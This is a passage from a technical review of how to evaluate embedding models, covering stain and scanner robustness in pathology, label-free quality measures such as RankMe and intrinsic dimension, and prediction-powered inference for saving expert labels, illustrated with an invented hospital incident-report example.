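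PathoROB has three data sets: Camelyon (lymph nodes with and without tumour), TCGA (several cancers) and Tolkach (six kinds of oesophageal tissue). *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises an early evaluation of 20 models, whose scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Several models from 2026 do better:

| Model | Camelyon | TCGA | Tolkach | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 0.619 | 0.768 | 0.469 |
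| Virchow2 | 0.806 | 0.822 | 0.955 | 0.861 |
| HERO | 0.836 | 0.884 | 0.956 | 0.892 |
| Mascaret | 0.907 | 0.893 | 0.972 | 0.924 |

The first three rows come from *HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026), a September report on a model trained on about 575,000 slides. HERO scored highest of the seven models in that comparison, but Mascaret had already scored higher in July. Mascaret is a fine-tuned version of an older model, Midnight-12k, which averaged 0.759. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to ten models and raised the average index from 0.72 to 0.87. Scores on clinical tasks also rose slightly, so the models did not become robust by losing useful information about the tissue.

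*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) describes a method that brings together the embeddings of the same tissue under different stains and scanners. It raised seven models' scores on the index to between 0.84 and 0.91. These scores are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers also used the index to choose which version of each model to keep. However, the models got better at matching tissue across scanners and stains that they had not seen in training.

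HERO's embeddings are still sensitive to staining. In another test, Li and colleagues used images of the same tissue with different scanners and stains, and checked whether each patch's counterpart was among its ten nearest neighbours. HERO succeeded for 79% of patches when only the scanner changed, 42% when only the stain changed and 28% when both did. The next-best model reached 17% when both changed.

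Results can look better when a classifier is trained on the embedding, because the classifier, like a linear probe, can learn to ignore the stain. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found encouraging robustness, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

### A margin for every patch

The PathoROB index has a serious gap, because a patch with no SO or OS neighbours contributes nothing to it. On Camelyon, with 11 neighbours per patch, only 10–46% of patches counted, depending on the model. Grisi and colleagues therefore search as far out as necessary to find the five nearest patches of each type. If d_SO and d_OS are the average distances to them, the margin is

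(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

If a patch is at distance 0.20 from patches of the same class at other centres, and 0.30 from patches of another class at its own centre, its margin is (0.30 − 0.20)/(0.30 + 0.20) = 0.20. A negative margin means that the centre influences the embedding more than the class does.

In a comparison of 20 models on Camelyon, median margins ranged from −0.44 to 0.20. The two models at opposite ends of that range had almost the same accuracy, about 97%, at telling tumour from normal tissue. For Hibou-L, the worse of the two, the nearest match from the other centre typically ranked 9,089th among 20,400 patches.

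The margin also predicted how much accuracy a model would lose to misleading training data. The researchers trained linear probes on samples in which class and centre coincided more and more closely. Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88–0.93 across the three data sets when test patches came from familiar centres and 0.64–0.85 when they came from new ones. The PathoROB index predicted these losses about as well, so the margin's main advantage is that it gives a value for each patch.

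Those values show weaknesses that a median can hide. Virchow2 and CONCH both had a median margin of 0.20 on Camelyon, but the margin was zero or negative for 12.9% of patches in Virchow2 and 22.5% in CONCH. For all 20 models, the worst tenth of patches had a negative average margin on every data set. By August 2026, *croma*, the software that calculates the margin, listed results for 25 pathology models, with Mascaret in first place. Mascaret's worst tenth of patches averaged −0.02 on Camelyon, −0.11 on TCGA and 0.01 on Tolkach. The centre effect has therefore become much weaker in the best models but has not disappeared.

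### Consistency with any recorded attribute

A broader proposal scores embeddings by how well they fit any attribute on file, such as a film's genre or a city's continent. Aboagye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Has Your Pre-Trained Model Improved?*, group the items by the attribute and model each group as a Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped cloud with its own centre and spread. The probability that an item with embedding x belongs to group k is then

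P(k | x) = P(x | k) P(k) / Σⱼ P(x | j) P(j)

P(k) is the group's share of the items, and P(x | k) is the density of its cloud at x. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that each item belongs to its recorded group. If three items have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is (−0.11 − 0.22 − 0.69)/3 = −0.34. A perfect score is 0. An embedding with no information about the attribute would score −0.69 with two equal groups and −1.61 with five, so comparing the scores for class and hospital requires allowing for this difference.

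The method assumes that the expert cares about the attribute. In a test on film recommendations, the ranking of models depended on which attribute the researchers used. Two models led throughout training when they grouped films by release year, but when they grouped films by genre, a simpler model overtook one of the two for part of the training.

The method also assumes that each group forms a roughly Gaussian cloud and has enough items to estimate the cloud's shape. 200 items per group is too few for 1,024 coordinates, so the researchers average the results over many random subsets of coordinates.

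The score also behaves more like a probe than like a neighbour check. Across the layers of three image models, its correlations with linear-probe accuracy on validation images were above 0.9. Because each cloud has its own spread, the method can give little weight to coordinates that vary widely within groups, so it can give a good score even when distances between embeddings depend more on other content than on the expert's distinction.

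Two features of the method could hide a subgroup failure. It limits the effect of outliers by dropping items whose probability of belonging to their own group is extremely low. If the children's double-dose reports lie far from the adults', it may drop them. The Gaussian can also widen to cover both clusters, which would give the children's reports a fairly high probability.

### Confounds, classes and labels that the records miss

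A good score on any of these audits applies only to the traits that someone recorded. In an example from Filiot and colleagues, three of five Dutch centres used the same scanner model, and the other two each used a different one. In the original Phikon-v2 embedding, patches from the first three centres formed a single cloud, while patches from each of the other two formed a separate cloud. An audit of only the first three centres would have found their patches well mixed and missed the scanner effect.

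The audit also needs each class to appear at several sites. If one centre supplies all the tumours and another supplies all the normal tissue, every neighbour matches on both class and centre or on neither. The 2025 ratio is then exactly 1 for any embedding, and the PathoROB index is undefined (0/0). According to the November fine-tuning paper, each site code in TCGA stands for one institution and one cancer type, so an analyst has to link codes from the same institution to separate the effects of institution and cancer type.

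Even when every class appears at every centre, the chance score may not be 0.5. Tolkach has six classes and three centres, with 500 patches in each combination. Each patch has 1,000 possible SO neighbours (same class, other centre) and 2,500 possible OS neighbours (other class, same centre), so random vectors would score about 0.29. Shuffling, as in the correction for CKA, gives the chance score for any data set.

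Recorded classes are often coarser than an expert's distinctions. Grisi and colleagues tested four models that embed whole slides of prostate tissue. With the labels "benign" and "cancer", the best model had a median margin of 0.26. With six grades of severity, its median fell to −0.14, and the other three models also had negative medians. The two tests used different samples, so the finer labels may not explain the whole drop. But adjacent grades look more alike than benign tissue and cancer do, so a centre's staining can more easily outweigh the difference between them. In the incident database, a tick box for "medication error" would likewise not show whether the embedding separates double doses from omitted ones.

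A low score can also reflect real differences between patients. Centres treat different patients, as de Jong and colleagues point out, so patches from one centre may lie close together partly because the patients resemble each other. A pathologist would have to look at some of the pairs to check whether this is the case.

### Breaking the score down by centre and class

A single index can hide a recorded subgroup that does badly. In another invented example, three centres contribute these neighbour counts:

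| Centre of the patch | SO neighbours | OS neighbours | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,500 | 500 | 0.90 |
| B | 3,600 | 400 | 0.90 |
| C | 50 | 450 | 0.10 |
| All | 8,150 | 1,350 | 0.86 |

The overall index of 0.86 is close to Virchow2's, but at centre C the staining almost completely outweighs the class. The same calculation works for each class or each combination of class and centre.

The overall index can improve as the failure gets worse. If centre C's patches moved so far from the rest that all their neighbours shared their class and centre, they would have no SO or OS neighbours. The index would then cover only the other two centres and rise to 8,100/9,000 = 0.90. The analyst should therefore also report what share of each centre's patches contributed to the index, or use the margin, which covers every patch.

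Published results show that an average can hide large differences between tissues and patient groups. UNI2-h averages 0.757 on PathoROB, but scores 0.923 on oesophageal tissue and 0.544 on lymph nodes. Grisi and colleagues also divided a larger version of the Tolkach data by patient source. Prov-GigaPath's median margin was 0.24 for patients from TCGA and 0.13 for the others, and all 20 models did better on the TCGA patients.

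Small subgroups need care because patches from one slide share the same stain and scan. In the January 2025 data, each combination of cancer and centre has 100 patches but only ten slides, so one badly stained slide affects a tenth of the patches.

If nobody recorded the relevant trait, the analyst can still read the items with the lowest margins and look for something they share. Grisi and colleagues suggest this use but have not yet tested it.

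## Tests of measures that use no labels

A metadata audit requires a record of each item's class and origin. Without those records, an analyst can still calculate a label-free measure from the embeddings. Such a measure cannot identify a mismatch with a particular expert, but several research groups have tested, on dozens or hundreds of models, whether models that match common human categories tend to score better on it.

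### Measures based on singular values

An embedding with 1,024 coordinates may vary along only a few directions. Singular values show how far the table of vectors extends along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, turn the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … into shares and calculate their entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread:

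pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

RankMe = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

The result is an "effective rank", roughly the number of directions the embedding uses. The table compares four equal singular values with a lopsided set.

| | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 0.25 each | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Entropy | 1.39 | 0.94 |
| RankMe | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| NE-Sum | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Condition number | 1 | 7 |

The ordinary rank counts singular values above zero, so it is 4 for both sets. NE-Sum divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest square, which makes it more sensitive to a single dominant direction. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest.

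Another measure, α-ReQ, describes how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next. It fits the curve λᵢ ∝ i^(−α) to the variances λᵢ, sorted from largest to smallest. Variances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 give α = 1, and the steeper series 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 gives α = 2. The researchers who proposed it argued that the best embeddings have an α close to 1.

### Measures based on distances

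Self-Cluster, from Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and Perozzi (2023), in *Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation*, compares the vectors with points scattered uniformly over a sphere. Let q be the average squared cosine between two different items, and let d be the number of coordinates. Uniform scatter gives q = 1/d on average, and the score is

(q − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d)

The score is 0 if the vectors are scattered uniformly and 1 if they are all identical. It also rises if the vectors lie in a narrow cone. If every pair of items in a 1,024-coordinate embedding had a cosine close to 0.8, the score would be about 0.64, even if the small differences between the cosines ranked all the pairs as the expert would.

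Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which the items vary. A coiled wire takes up three dimensions, but a single number gives any position along it, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. The TwoNN estimator uses the distances from each item to its nearest neighbour (r₁) and its second nearest (r₂). In a space with many dimensions, a slightly larger radius takes in much more volume, so the second neighbour is barely farther away than the first. The median ratio r₂/r₁ is 2 in one dimension and 1.07 in ten. With N items, the estimate is

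dimension = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

Three items with ratios of 1.05, 1.10 and 1.20 give 3/0.326, or about 9.

The estimator assumes that items are scattered at random, and it can fail when they are not. In *IdEst*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) spaced up to 200 points evenly along a helix, so that most points had two neighbours at almost the same distance. The logarithms of the distance ratios were therefore close to zero, and the estimate grew without limit although the true dimension was 1. Near-duplicates lower the estimate instead. If 5% of the hospital's incident reports were near-copies with a ratio of 30, an estimate of 10 would fall to about 4.

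Persistence comes from topology, the study of shape and connection. A ball grows around each item until neighbouring balls touch and merge into clumps. *Topological Metric for Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (Shestov, Klenitskiy and colleagues, 2025) adds up how long separate clumps and loops last as the balls grow, then divides by the largest distance between two items. For clumps alone, the sum is the length of the shortest network that connects all the items. Four points on a line score 1, the corners of a square score 3/1.41 = 2.1, and four points at equal distances from each other score 3. For n items spread over a d-dimensional shape, the clump score grows roughly as n^(1 − 1/d), so persistence tends to rise with intrinsic dimension.

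### The 260-model comparison

*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, August 2026) is the broadest test. It calculated these measures, except persistence, for 260 vision models and checked whether the scores ranked the models in the same order as their accuracy on six main image data sets did.

The researchers measured accuracy with a linear probe fitted by least squares and a neighbour probe that gave each test image the label of its nearest training image by cosine similarity. Many of the models are closely related, so the researchers resampled whole groups of similar models when they tested whether the results could be due to chance.

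| Data set | Intrinsic dimension: linear | Intrinsic dimension: neighbour | RankMe: linear | RankMe: neighbour | Condition number: linear | Condition number: neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | −0.60 | −0.55 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| ImageNet (objects) | −0.63 | −0.67 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | −0.37 | −0.37 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
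| Flowers-102 (flowers) | −0.76 | −0.69 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | −0.18 | −0.21 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

These are rank correlations across models. Intrinsic dimension was the only measure whose correlation with linear-probe accuracy was statistically significant and in the same direction on all six data sets. Models with a lower dimension tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strong for flowers (−0.76) and weak for scenes (−0.18). If dimension and accuracy both follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, the model with the lower dimension is more accurate in about 78% of random pairs for flowers and 56% for scenes, compared with 50% by chance.

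Model size could explain the result, since larger models might have both lower intrinsic dimensions and higher accuracy. After the researchers controlled for the number of parameters, intrinsic dimension still predicted accuracy on five of the six data sets. On the sixth, scenes, the correlation fell to −0.02.

With the linear probe, RankMe's correlation with accuracy was weaker on average than intrinsic dimension's (0.30 compared with 0.46, ignoring signs), but RankMe did better on scenes and satellite images. The condition number's correlation with accuracy under this probe was largely a product of the classifier, because the condition number directly affects how stable a least-squares solution is. With the neighbour probe, the correlation was close to zero on four of the six data sets.

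α-ReQ was unreliable because the result depended on which part of the curve the researchers fitted. On the flower images, changing the range moved the correlation between α and accuracy from about 0.3 to about −0.3, and both values were statistically significant.

Self-Cluster was weak with the linear probe but reached −0.36 to −0.60 with the neighbour probe. Its average strength there (0.51) was slightly higher than that of intrinsic dimension (0.46). Arputharaj and colleagues discount this improvement because the measure and the probe both rely on similarities between pairs. But the neighbour probe is closer to the intended use for an analyst who will search the embedding for similar items, so the case for intrinsic dimension as the best single measure is weaker for search than for classification.

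### Effects of architecture and training

RankMe was more dependable when the researchers compared models within each of four architecture families. It had a significant positive correlation in 23 of 24 combinations of family and data set, ranging from 0.36 to 0.94. On CIFAR-100, the correlation was 0.24 across all models but at least 0.60 within every family. Intrinsic dimension became less dependable. For ResNets, a widely used family of image networks, its correlation was significant on only two of the six data sets.

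RankMe may succeed within families largely because of vector length. Longer embeddings can span more directions, and within a family they often belong to larger, more accurate models. When the models were grouped by vector length instead, RankMe's correlation on CIFAR-100 was indistinguishable from zero in three of four groups. The correlation for intrinsic dimension remained significant in all four, ranging from −0.42 to −0.80.

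The correlation also depended on the training method. For the 32 self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled images, Self-Cluster's correlations with the linear probe ranged from −0.63 to −0.91 on five data sets. For the 209 supervised models, it had no significant correlation on any of the six data sets. Many self-supervised methods are designed to spread the vectors out during training, unlike ordinary supervised training.

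Intrinsic dimension also worked well for self-supervised models on the same five data sets (correlations of −0.46 to −0.88), but not on satellite images. There, with the neighbour probe, the correlation was +0.52, so an analyst who chose the model with the lowest dimension would tend to pick a worse one.

These differences help explain why earlier, narrower studies were more encouraging. Garrido and colleagues trained 110 models with five self-supervised methods and warned that RankMe should only be used to compare runs of the same method. For such runs, choosing training settings by RankMe instead of by labels lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average. They also calculated RankMe on the output of an extra network layer that developers normally discard after training. Arputharaj and colleagues had to use the ordinary embeddings because public models rarely include that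 layer.

Mordacq and colleagues tested 33 self-supervised models with an estimator of intrinsic dimension based on the shortest connecting network, and found rank correlations of about −0.8 between estimated dimension and accuracy. Models trained on images and captions deviated most from this pattern. They also used the estimator to choose training settings. For the training method I-JEPA, the settings chosen by intrinsic dimension gave 66.4% accuracy, compared with 61.9% for those chosen by RankMe and a maximum of 66.5%. For VICReg, choosing by RankMe gave the best available model, at 69.1%, while choosing by intrinsic dimension gave one with 65.5%.

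### Results for text

Results for images may not hold for written reports. In *From Topology to Retrieval*, Rottach, Rudman and colleagues (2025) tested 27 text-embedding models on 11 search data sets. They trained a program to predict search quality from one or more geometric measures, then tested it on data sets not used in training.

Predictions from TwoNN intrinsic dimension correlated with actual search quality at only 0.04–0.08. Predictions from effective rank reached 0.42–0.47, and a combination of 15 kinds of measure reached 0.70 on one of the search scores. The test's design may partly explain the poor result for intrinsic dimension, because the program had to compare values across collections that themselves differ in dimension.

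The combined prediction also relies partly on labels, because the program learned from data sets in which people had already judged which documents were relevant to each query. An analyst could reuse those public judgements without buying new ones, but would have to assume that the same relationship holds for incident reports.

### Persistence in finance, user modelling and recommendation

In December 2025, Shestov and colleagues reported better results for persistence than for RankMe. They tested both on bank transactions, records of online shoppers' behaviour and film ratings. The bank models predicted a customer's gender or age group, and the shopper models predicted future behaviour such as purchases.

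| Task | Persistence | RankMe |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing settings, bank data | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Choosing when to stop training, bank data | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Choosing settings, shopper data | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Choosing settings, film recommendation | 0.76 | 0.66 |

These are again rank correlations with performance. The practical gain was smaller than you might expect from some of them. On the bank data, choosing settings by persistence gave an average performance score of 0.728, compared with 0.710 for RankMe.

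The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Shestov and colleagues trained variants of a few methods to find the best settings, whereas Arputharaj and colleagues compared finished public models with different architectures and training data. The persistence paper did not test intrinsic dimension, and the 260-model comparison did not test persistence. Shestov and colleagues also varied the length of the embeddings, from 32 to 1,024 coordinates in the bank experiments, so persistence may have benefited from embedding length in the same way as RankMe.

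A more serious problem is that the direction of the relationship varied. Higher persistence went with better performance on the bank and shopper data, but lower values were better in film recommendation, where the researchers reported correlations without their signs. Someone with no labels would therefore not know whether to choose the highest score or the lowest.

The vision results add to the difficulty, because persistence tends to rise with intrinsic dimension, yet the better vision models usually had a lower dimension. The best dimension depends on which distinctions the task needs. An embedding with too few dimensions may merge items that should stay apart, but if the necessary distinctions survive, fewer dimensions make them easier to learn. Mordacq and colleagues cite a theoretical result in which the error on new items shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of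 training items and d is the intrinsic dimension. With 10,000 training items, that factor is 0.63 for 20 dimensions and 0.40 for 10.

Even within one field, a label-free score can rise whether accuracy improves or worsens. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Validation-Free Intrinsic Quality Estimation for Large-Scale Face Recognition Datasets*, trained face-recognition models on increasingly large sets of photographs. As the sets grew, normalised effective rank rose from 0.882 to 0.964 and accuracy rose from 90.4% to 96.3%. They then gave 40% of the photographs in the middle-sized set the wrong identity. Effective rank rose again, from 0.916 to 0.994, but accuracy fell from 94.4% to 72.0%. A measure that uses labels, the share of nearest neighbours with the same recorded identity, distinguished the two cases. It stayed near 0.98 as the clean data grew but fell to 0.40 with the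 false identities.

### Benchmark accuracy and expert groupings

All of these studies produce one score for each model or training set and compare it with average performance. The pharmacist at the invented hospital may have only one model and wants to know which reports that model misplaces. Even a score that correlated perfectly with performance across 260 models would only identify the best of them, which might still place reports of double doses next to reports of storage faults.

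The benchmark labels may also differ from the expert's categories. Intrinsic dimension predicted accuracy best for object categories and less well for scenes and satellite images. Suppose two models are identical except that one has lost all information about the cause of an incident but kept information about the drug. Its embeddings vary in fewer independent ways, so their intrinsic dimension is lower. Lower intrinsic dimension went with higher accuracy for objects, so by that rule this model would look better, although it is useless to the pharmacist.

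A measure's correlation with accuracy can even change sign depending on how the analyst uses the vectors. Arputharaj and colleagues included photographs of textures among four additional data sets. On these images, and across the same models, RankMe had a correlation of −0.40 with linear-probe accuracy and 0.53 with neighbour-probe accuracy.

### A collapsed subgroup of 2%

A global score can also miss a severe failure in a small group. Suppose 1,000 reports have embeddings with 100 coordinates and vary equally in every direction, so RankMe is about 100. The embeddings of the 20 reports about children then collapse onto a single vector of ordinary length, so a report of a double dose has the same embedding as a report of a storage fault. The squared singular value is now about 2,980 in the direction of that vector and 980 in each of the other 99 directions, but RankMe only falls from 100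 to 99.8.

The other measures barely change either. Only 190 of the 499,500 pairs of reports become identical, which raises Self-Cluster by about 0.0004. The shortest connecting network loses 19 of its 999 links, so the clump part of persistence falls by roughly 2%. Intrinsic dimension might not change at all, because if the children's reports were already each other's nearest neighbours, shrinking their cluster a thousandfold would not change any ratio r₂/r₁. In the 260-model comparison, the estimated dimension typically varied by 7.6% from one batch of images to the next, so even a 2% change would have been hard to notice.

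If the hospital has recorded age, the analyst can calculate RankMe for the children's reports alone. RankMe would be 1 if all 20 vectors were identical and can never exceed 20, so the right comparison is with random sets of 20 adult reports. But this check detects only a collapse. If the children's reports kept their normal spread but all moved together towards the storage faults, RankMe within the group would hardly change.

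When nobody has recorded the trait, measures calculated around individual items are more promising than global scores. Rottach and colleagues calculated such measures from each document's 100 nearest neighbours and used them to predict whether searches returned the document very often or very rarely. The predictions were right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The analyst could use such predictions to choose reports for a pharmacist to read, although a report that searches seldom return may just describe an unusual incident.

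### Checks before buying labels

Label-free measures are most useful for finding an embedding that has collapsed as a whole. This can happen when training fails or when a software fault sends the same text to the model every time. If 1,000 varied reports produce a RankMe close to 1, the analyst should look for the cause before asking a pharmacist to label anything. Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 images to get a stable estimate, but far fewer items are enough to reveal a collapse this severe.

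A less extreme score has to be compared with another, such as the score of the previous version of the same model on the same reports. A sudden drop is a reason to investigate, but a high score doesn't mean the embedding is good. Garrido and colleagues describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and random vectors would score very well on RankMe.

The measures can also narrow down the settings for one training method, especially if earlier labelled experiments have shown whether higher or lower values are better. They are quick enough to calculate for every candidate. For one large vision model, Mordacq and colleagues needed 13 minutes to estimate intrinsic dimension and more than five hours to train a linear probe. The analyst can then use the pharmacist's time on the few models that remain.

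## Studies of how to stretch a small set of expert labels

Once the analyst has a short list of models, the pharmacist can start labelling. Suppose the invented hospital now has 10,100 incident reports, which the analyst has clustered by their embeddings. The pharmacist reads a few typical reports from each cluster and names the cluster's cause, which gives every report an implied label. The analyst wants to estimate the share of reports for which the pharmacist would name a different cause after reading the report. An analyst who uses neighbours instead of clusters can take the most common recorded cause among a report's ten nearest neighbours as its implied label.

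Let Y be 1 if the pharmacist's label differs from the implied label and 0 if it does not. The mismatch rate is the average of Y over all reports. The pharmacist labels 100 reports drawn at random and finds 25 mismatches, so the estimate is 25%, with a 95% interval of about 16.5% to 33.5%. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many labels. It is cheaper to have a language model name the cause of every report. Let f be 1 if the model's answer differs from the implied label and 0 if it does not. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the pharmacist's labels with the model's answers to estimate the mismatch rate.

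### How the correction works

The mismatch rate splits into two averages:

E[Y] = E[f] + E[Y − f]

The first is the rate that the machine predicts, and the second is the amount by which the machine is off. PPI estimates the first from the N reports without expert labels and the second from the n reports with them:

estimate = (average f on unlabelled reports) + (average of Y − f on labelled reports)

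In the example, the machine predicts mismatches for 18% of the 10,000 unlabelled reports. On the 100 labelled reports it predicts 20%, while the pharmacist finds 25%. The estimate is 18% + (25% − 20%) = 23%.

The machine can be badly biased without biasing this estimate. If it misses many mismatches, the first average is too low, but the second is too high by the same amount because the labelled reports are a random sample of the same collection. If the machine never predicts a mismatch, the first average is 0 and the second is the pharmacist's 25%, so the estimate is 25%.

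The correction only works if the labelled reports are a random sample and the predictions do not depend on them. If the analyst refines the language model's instructions by testing them on the 100 labelled reports, the model will look more accurate on those reports than it is on the other 10,000, and the correction will be too small. The result also applies only to this pharmacist's view of causes.

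### How much the predictions are worth

Full weight on the predictions is not always best. A more general version, PPI++, multiplies them by a weight λ:

estimate = (average Y) + λ × (average f on unlabelled reports − average f on labelled reports)

The estimate is the pharmacist's 25% when λ = 0 and 23% when λ = 1. The bracketed term is −2 points because the labelled sample happened to contain slightly more apparent mismatches than the rest of the collection. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate because the two averages of f are equal in expectation.

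Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, a paper from March, work out what the best weight achieves. The variance of the estimate is

σ_Y²/n + λ²σ_f²(1/N + 1/n) − 2λ Cov(Y, f)/n

where σ_Y² and σ_f² are the variances of Y and f. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

λ* = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) σ_f²]

Putting this back into the variance gives

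(σ_Y²/n) × [1 − ρ² × N/(n + N)]

where ρ is the correlation between Y and f. When N is much larger than n, the bracket becomes 1 − ρ², so the variance falls by the squared correlation, and n labels do the work of n/(1 − ρ²).

| Correlation between machine and expert | Fall in variance | Value of 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 110 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 133 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 196 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 526 |

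Suppose that 17 of the pharmacist's 25 mismatches are among the machine's 20. The machine then agrees with the pharmacist on 89 of the 100 reports, and the correlation is 0.69. The best weight is 0.74, the estimate is 23.5%, and the interval narrows to about 17.4% to 29.7%. This improvement is smaller than an analyst might expect from 89% agreement. A different formula would not help much, because for yes-or-no labels and predictions, PPI++ with the best weight already reaches the theoretical limit for large samples.

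In simulations with 50 labels, Chen and colleagues found that the gains from a larger unlabelled pool also levelled off, at about 10–20 unlabelled items per label. The hospital has 100 per label, so it could run the language model on 2,000 reports instead of 10,000 and lose little.

### Savings in published studies

Chen and colleagues also calculated how many labels three medical studies would need to detect a difference of a given size 80% of the time.

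| Task and predictor | Squared correlation | Labels alone | Labels with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of two pancreas cell types, from donor identity | 0.14 | 785 | 740 |
| Share of two pancreas cell types, from 20 genes | 0.98 | 785 | 306 |
| Average blood pressure, from age, sex and body measurements | 0.26 | 187 | 142 |
| Rate of melanoma, from image embeddings | Below 0.05 | 1,334 | 1,296 |

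The 20-gene predictor is almost perfect, but it saves 61% of the labels rather than 98% because the pool had only 500 unlabelled cells. The target precision requires about 785 cells in total, so even perfect predictions would leave about 285 to label.

The melanoma result is more discouraging for detecting rare mismatches. The classifier ranked a random melanoma above a random harmless lesion 83% of the time, but only 1.8% of the images showed melanoma, and the predictions reduced the number of labels needed by only about 3%. When an outcome is rare, false alarms easily outnumber true cases. For example, if a machine detects 80% of mismatches and raises a false alarm on 5% of other reports, the squared correlation between its predictions and the pharmacist's labels would be 0.58 when a quarter of all reports are mismatched, but 0.18 when 2% are.

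*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, August 2026) measures how many human labels automatic metrics save when researchers compare machine-translation systems. For each pair of systems, it correlates the differences in human scores with the differences in automatic scores, sentence by sentence. The average squared correlation is the share of human judgements that the metric saves. On four collections of translations, the best metric saved between 9% and 19%, while BLEU, an old metric that counts shared phrases, saved at most 1.4%.

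A metric can rank whole systems well and still barely reduce the number of human judgements needed. On English–Chinese translations, the metric eBLEU correlated at 0.91 with people's average scores for the systems, but it would have saved only 1.1% of the judgements, because PPI depends on the machine being right about individual items. An analyst should therefore choose the language model for the hospital by its correlation with the pharmacist on single reports. A few dozen labels are enough for a rough estimate of that correlation.

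The same study also computed intervals without the correction, using only scores from GEMBA, a metric that uses a language model as the judge. These intervals were very narrow, but they contained the true difference about 30% of the time instead of 95%. PPI intervals that used the same scores contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human scores alone.

With only 20 labels, the standard PPI test detected a difference between two equally good systems too often, in 7–12% of simulations instead of the intended 5%. The test estimates the variances and the weight λ from the same few labels, so it understates the uncertainty. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the score differences at random and recalculates everything, kept the rate at about 5%, but it assumes that the differences are symmetric. Gao and colleagues also found that judging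 both systems on the same sentences was nearly always more efficient. For two embedding models, this means comparing both with the pharmacist's labels for the same reports.

### Choosing which reports to label

So far the pharmacist has labelled a simple random sample, but the machine's predictions can also guide which reports to label. In stratified sampling, the analyst divides the reports into groups, or strata, with similar machine scores and draws a random sample from each. In uncertainty-based selection, the analyst gives reports with uncertain predictions a higher chance of selection.

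Suppose half of the 10,000 reports have uncertain predictions and a true mismatch rate of 40%, and the other half have confident predictions and a rate of 10%. The overall rate is 25%. An analyst who sends the pharmacist 80 reports with uncertain predictions and 20 with confident ones can expect 32 + 2 = 34 mismatches. The raw rate of 34% is too high because reports with uncertain predictions make up 80% of the sample but only half of the full set.

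Reweighting removes this bias. Each uncertain report had an 80 in 5,000 chance of selection, so it counts as 62.5 reports, and each confident one counts as 250. The 32 uncertain and 2 confident mismatches therefore represent 32 × 62.5 + 2 × 250 = 2,500 mismatches, or 25% of the 10,000 reports.

Unbiased estimates can still be imprecise, and the split of the labels matters a great deal:

| Uncertain reports labelled | Confident reports labelled | Standard error, in points | Equivalent random labels |
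|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 4.06 | 114 |
| 62 | 38 | 3.95 | 120 |
| 80 | 20 | 4.33 | 100 |
| 95 | 5 | 7.16 | 37 |

Here the estimate uses only the labels, without a PPI correction. An even split beats a simple random sample because the sample can no longer contain too many reports of one kind by chance. The best split, 62 to 38, follows Neyman allocation, which makes each stratum's share of the labels proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. A split of 80 to 20 does no better than a random sample, and 95 to 5 does far worse. At 95 to 5, each labeled confident report represents 1,000 others, so one unexpected mismatch moves the estimate by ten points.

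### Routing reports among several models

Large language models usually cost more to run than small ones, so an analyst may also have to decide which model reads which report. In May, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a method that makes this choice for each item. It selects one or more predictors, then requests an expert label with a probability π that rises with the expected size of the prediction error. Each item contributes

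λf + (Y − λf) × ξ/π

to the average, where ξ is 1 if the expert labels the item and 0 otherwise. Since ξ equals 1 with probability π, the average of ξ/π is 1, the two λf terms cancel, and Y remains. This holds however poor the predictions are, provided that π is above zero for every item. If the analyst never sends confident predictions to the expert, nothing can correct them.

Tests of the method covered 47 combinations of data set, prediction cost and budget. Its 90% intervals were on average about 20% narrower than those from expert labels alone, compared with 12.8% narrower for the best earlier method, and they contained the true value about 91% of the time. Getting intervals 20% narrower from expert labels alone would take about 56% more labels, because width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels.

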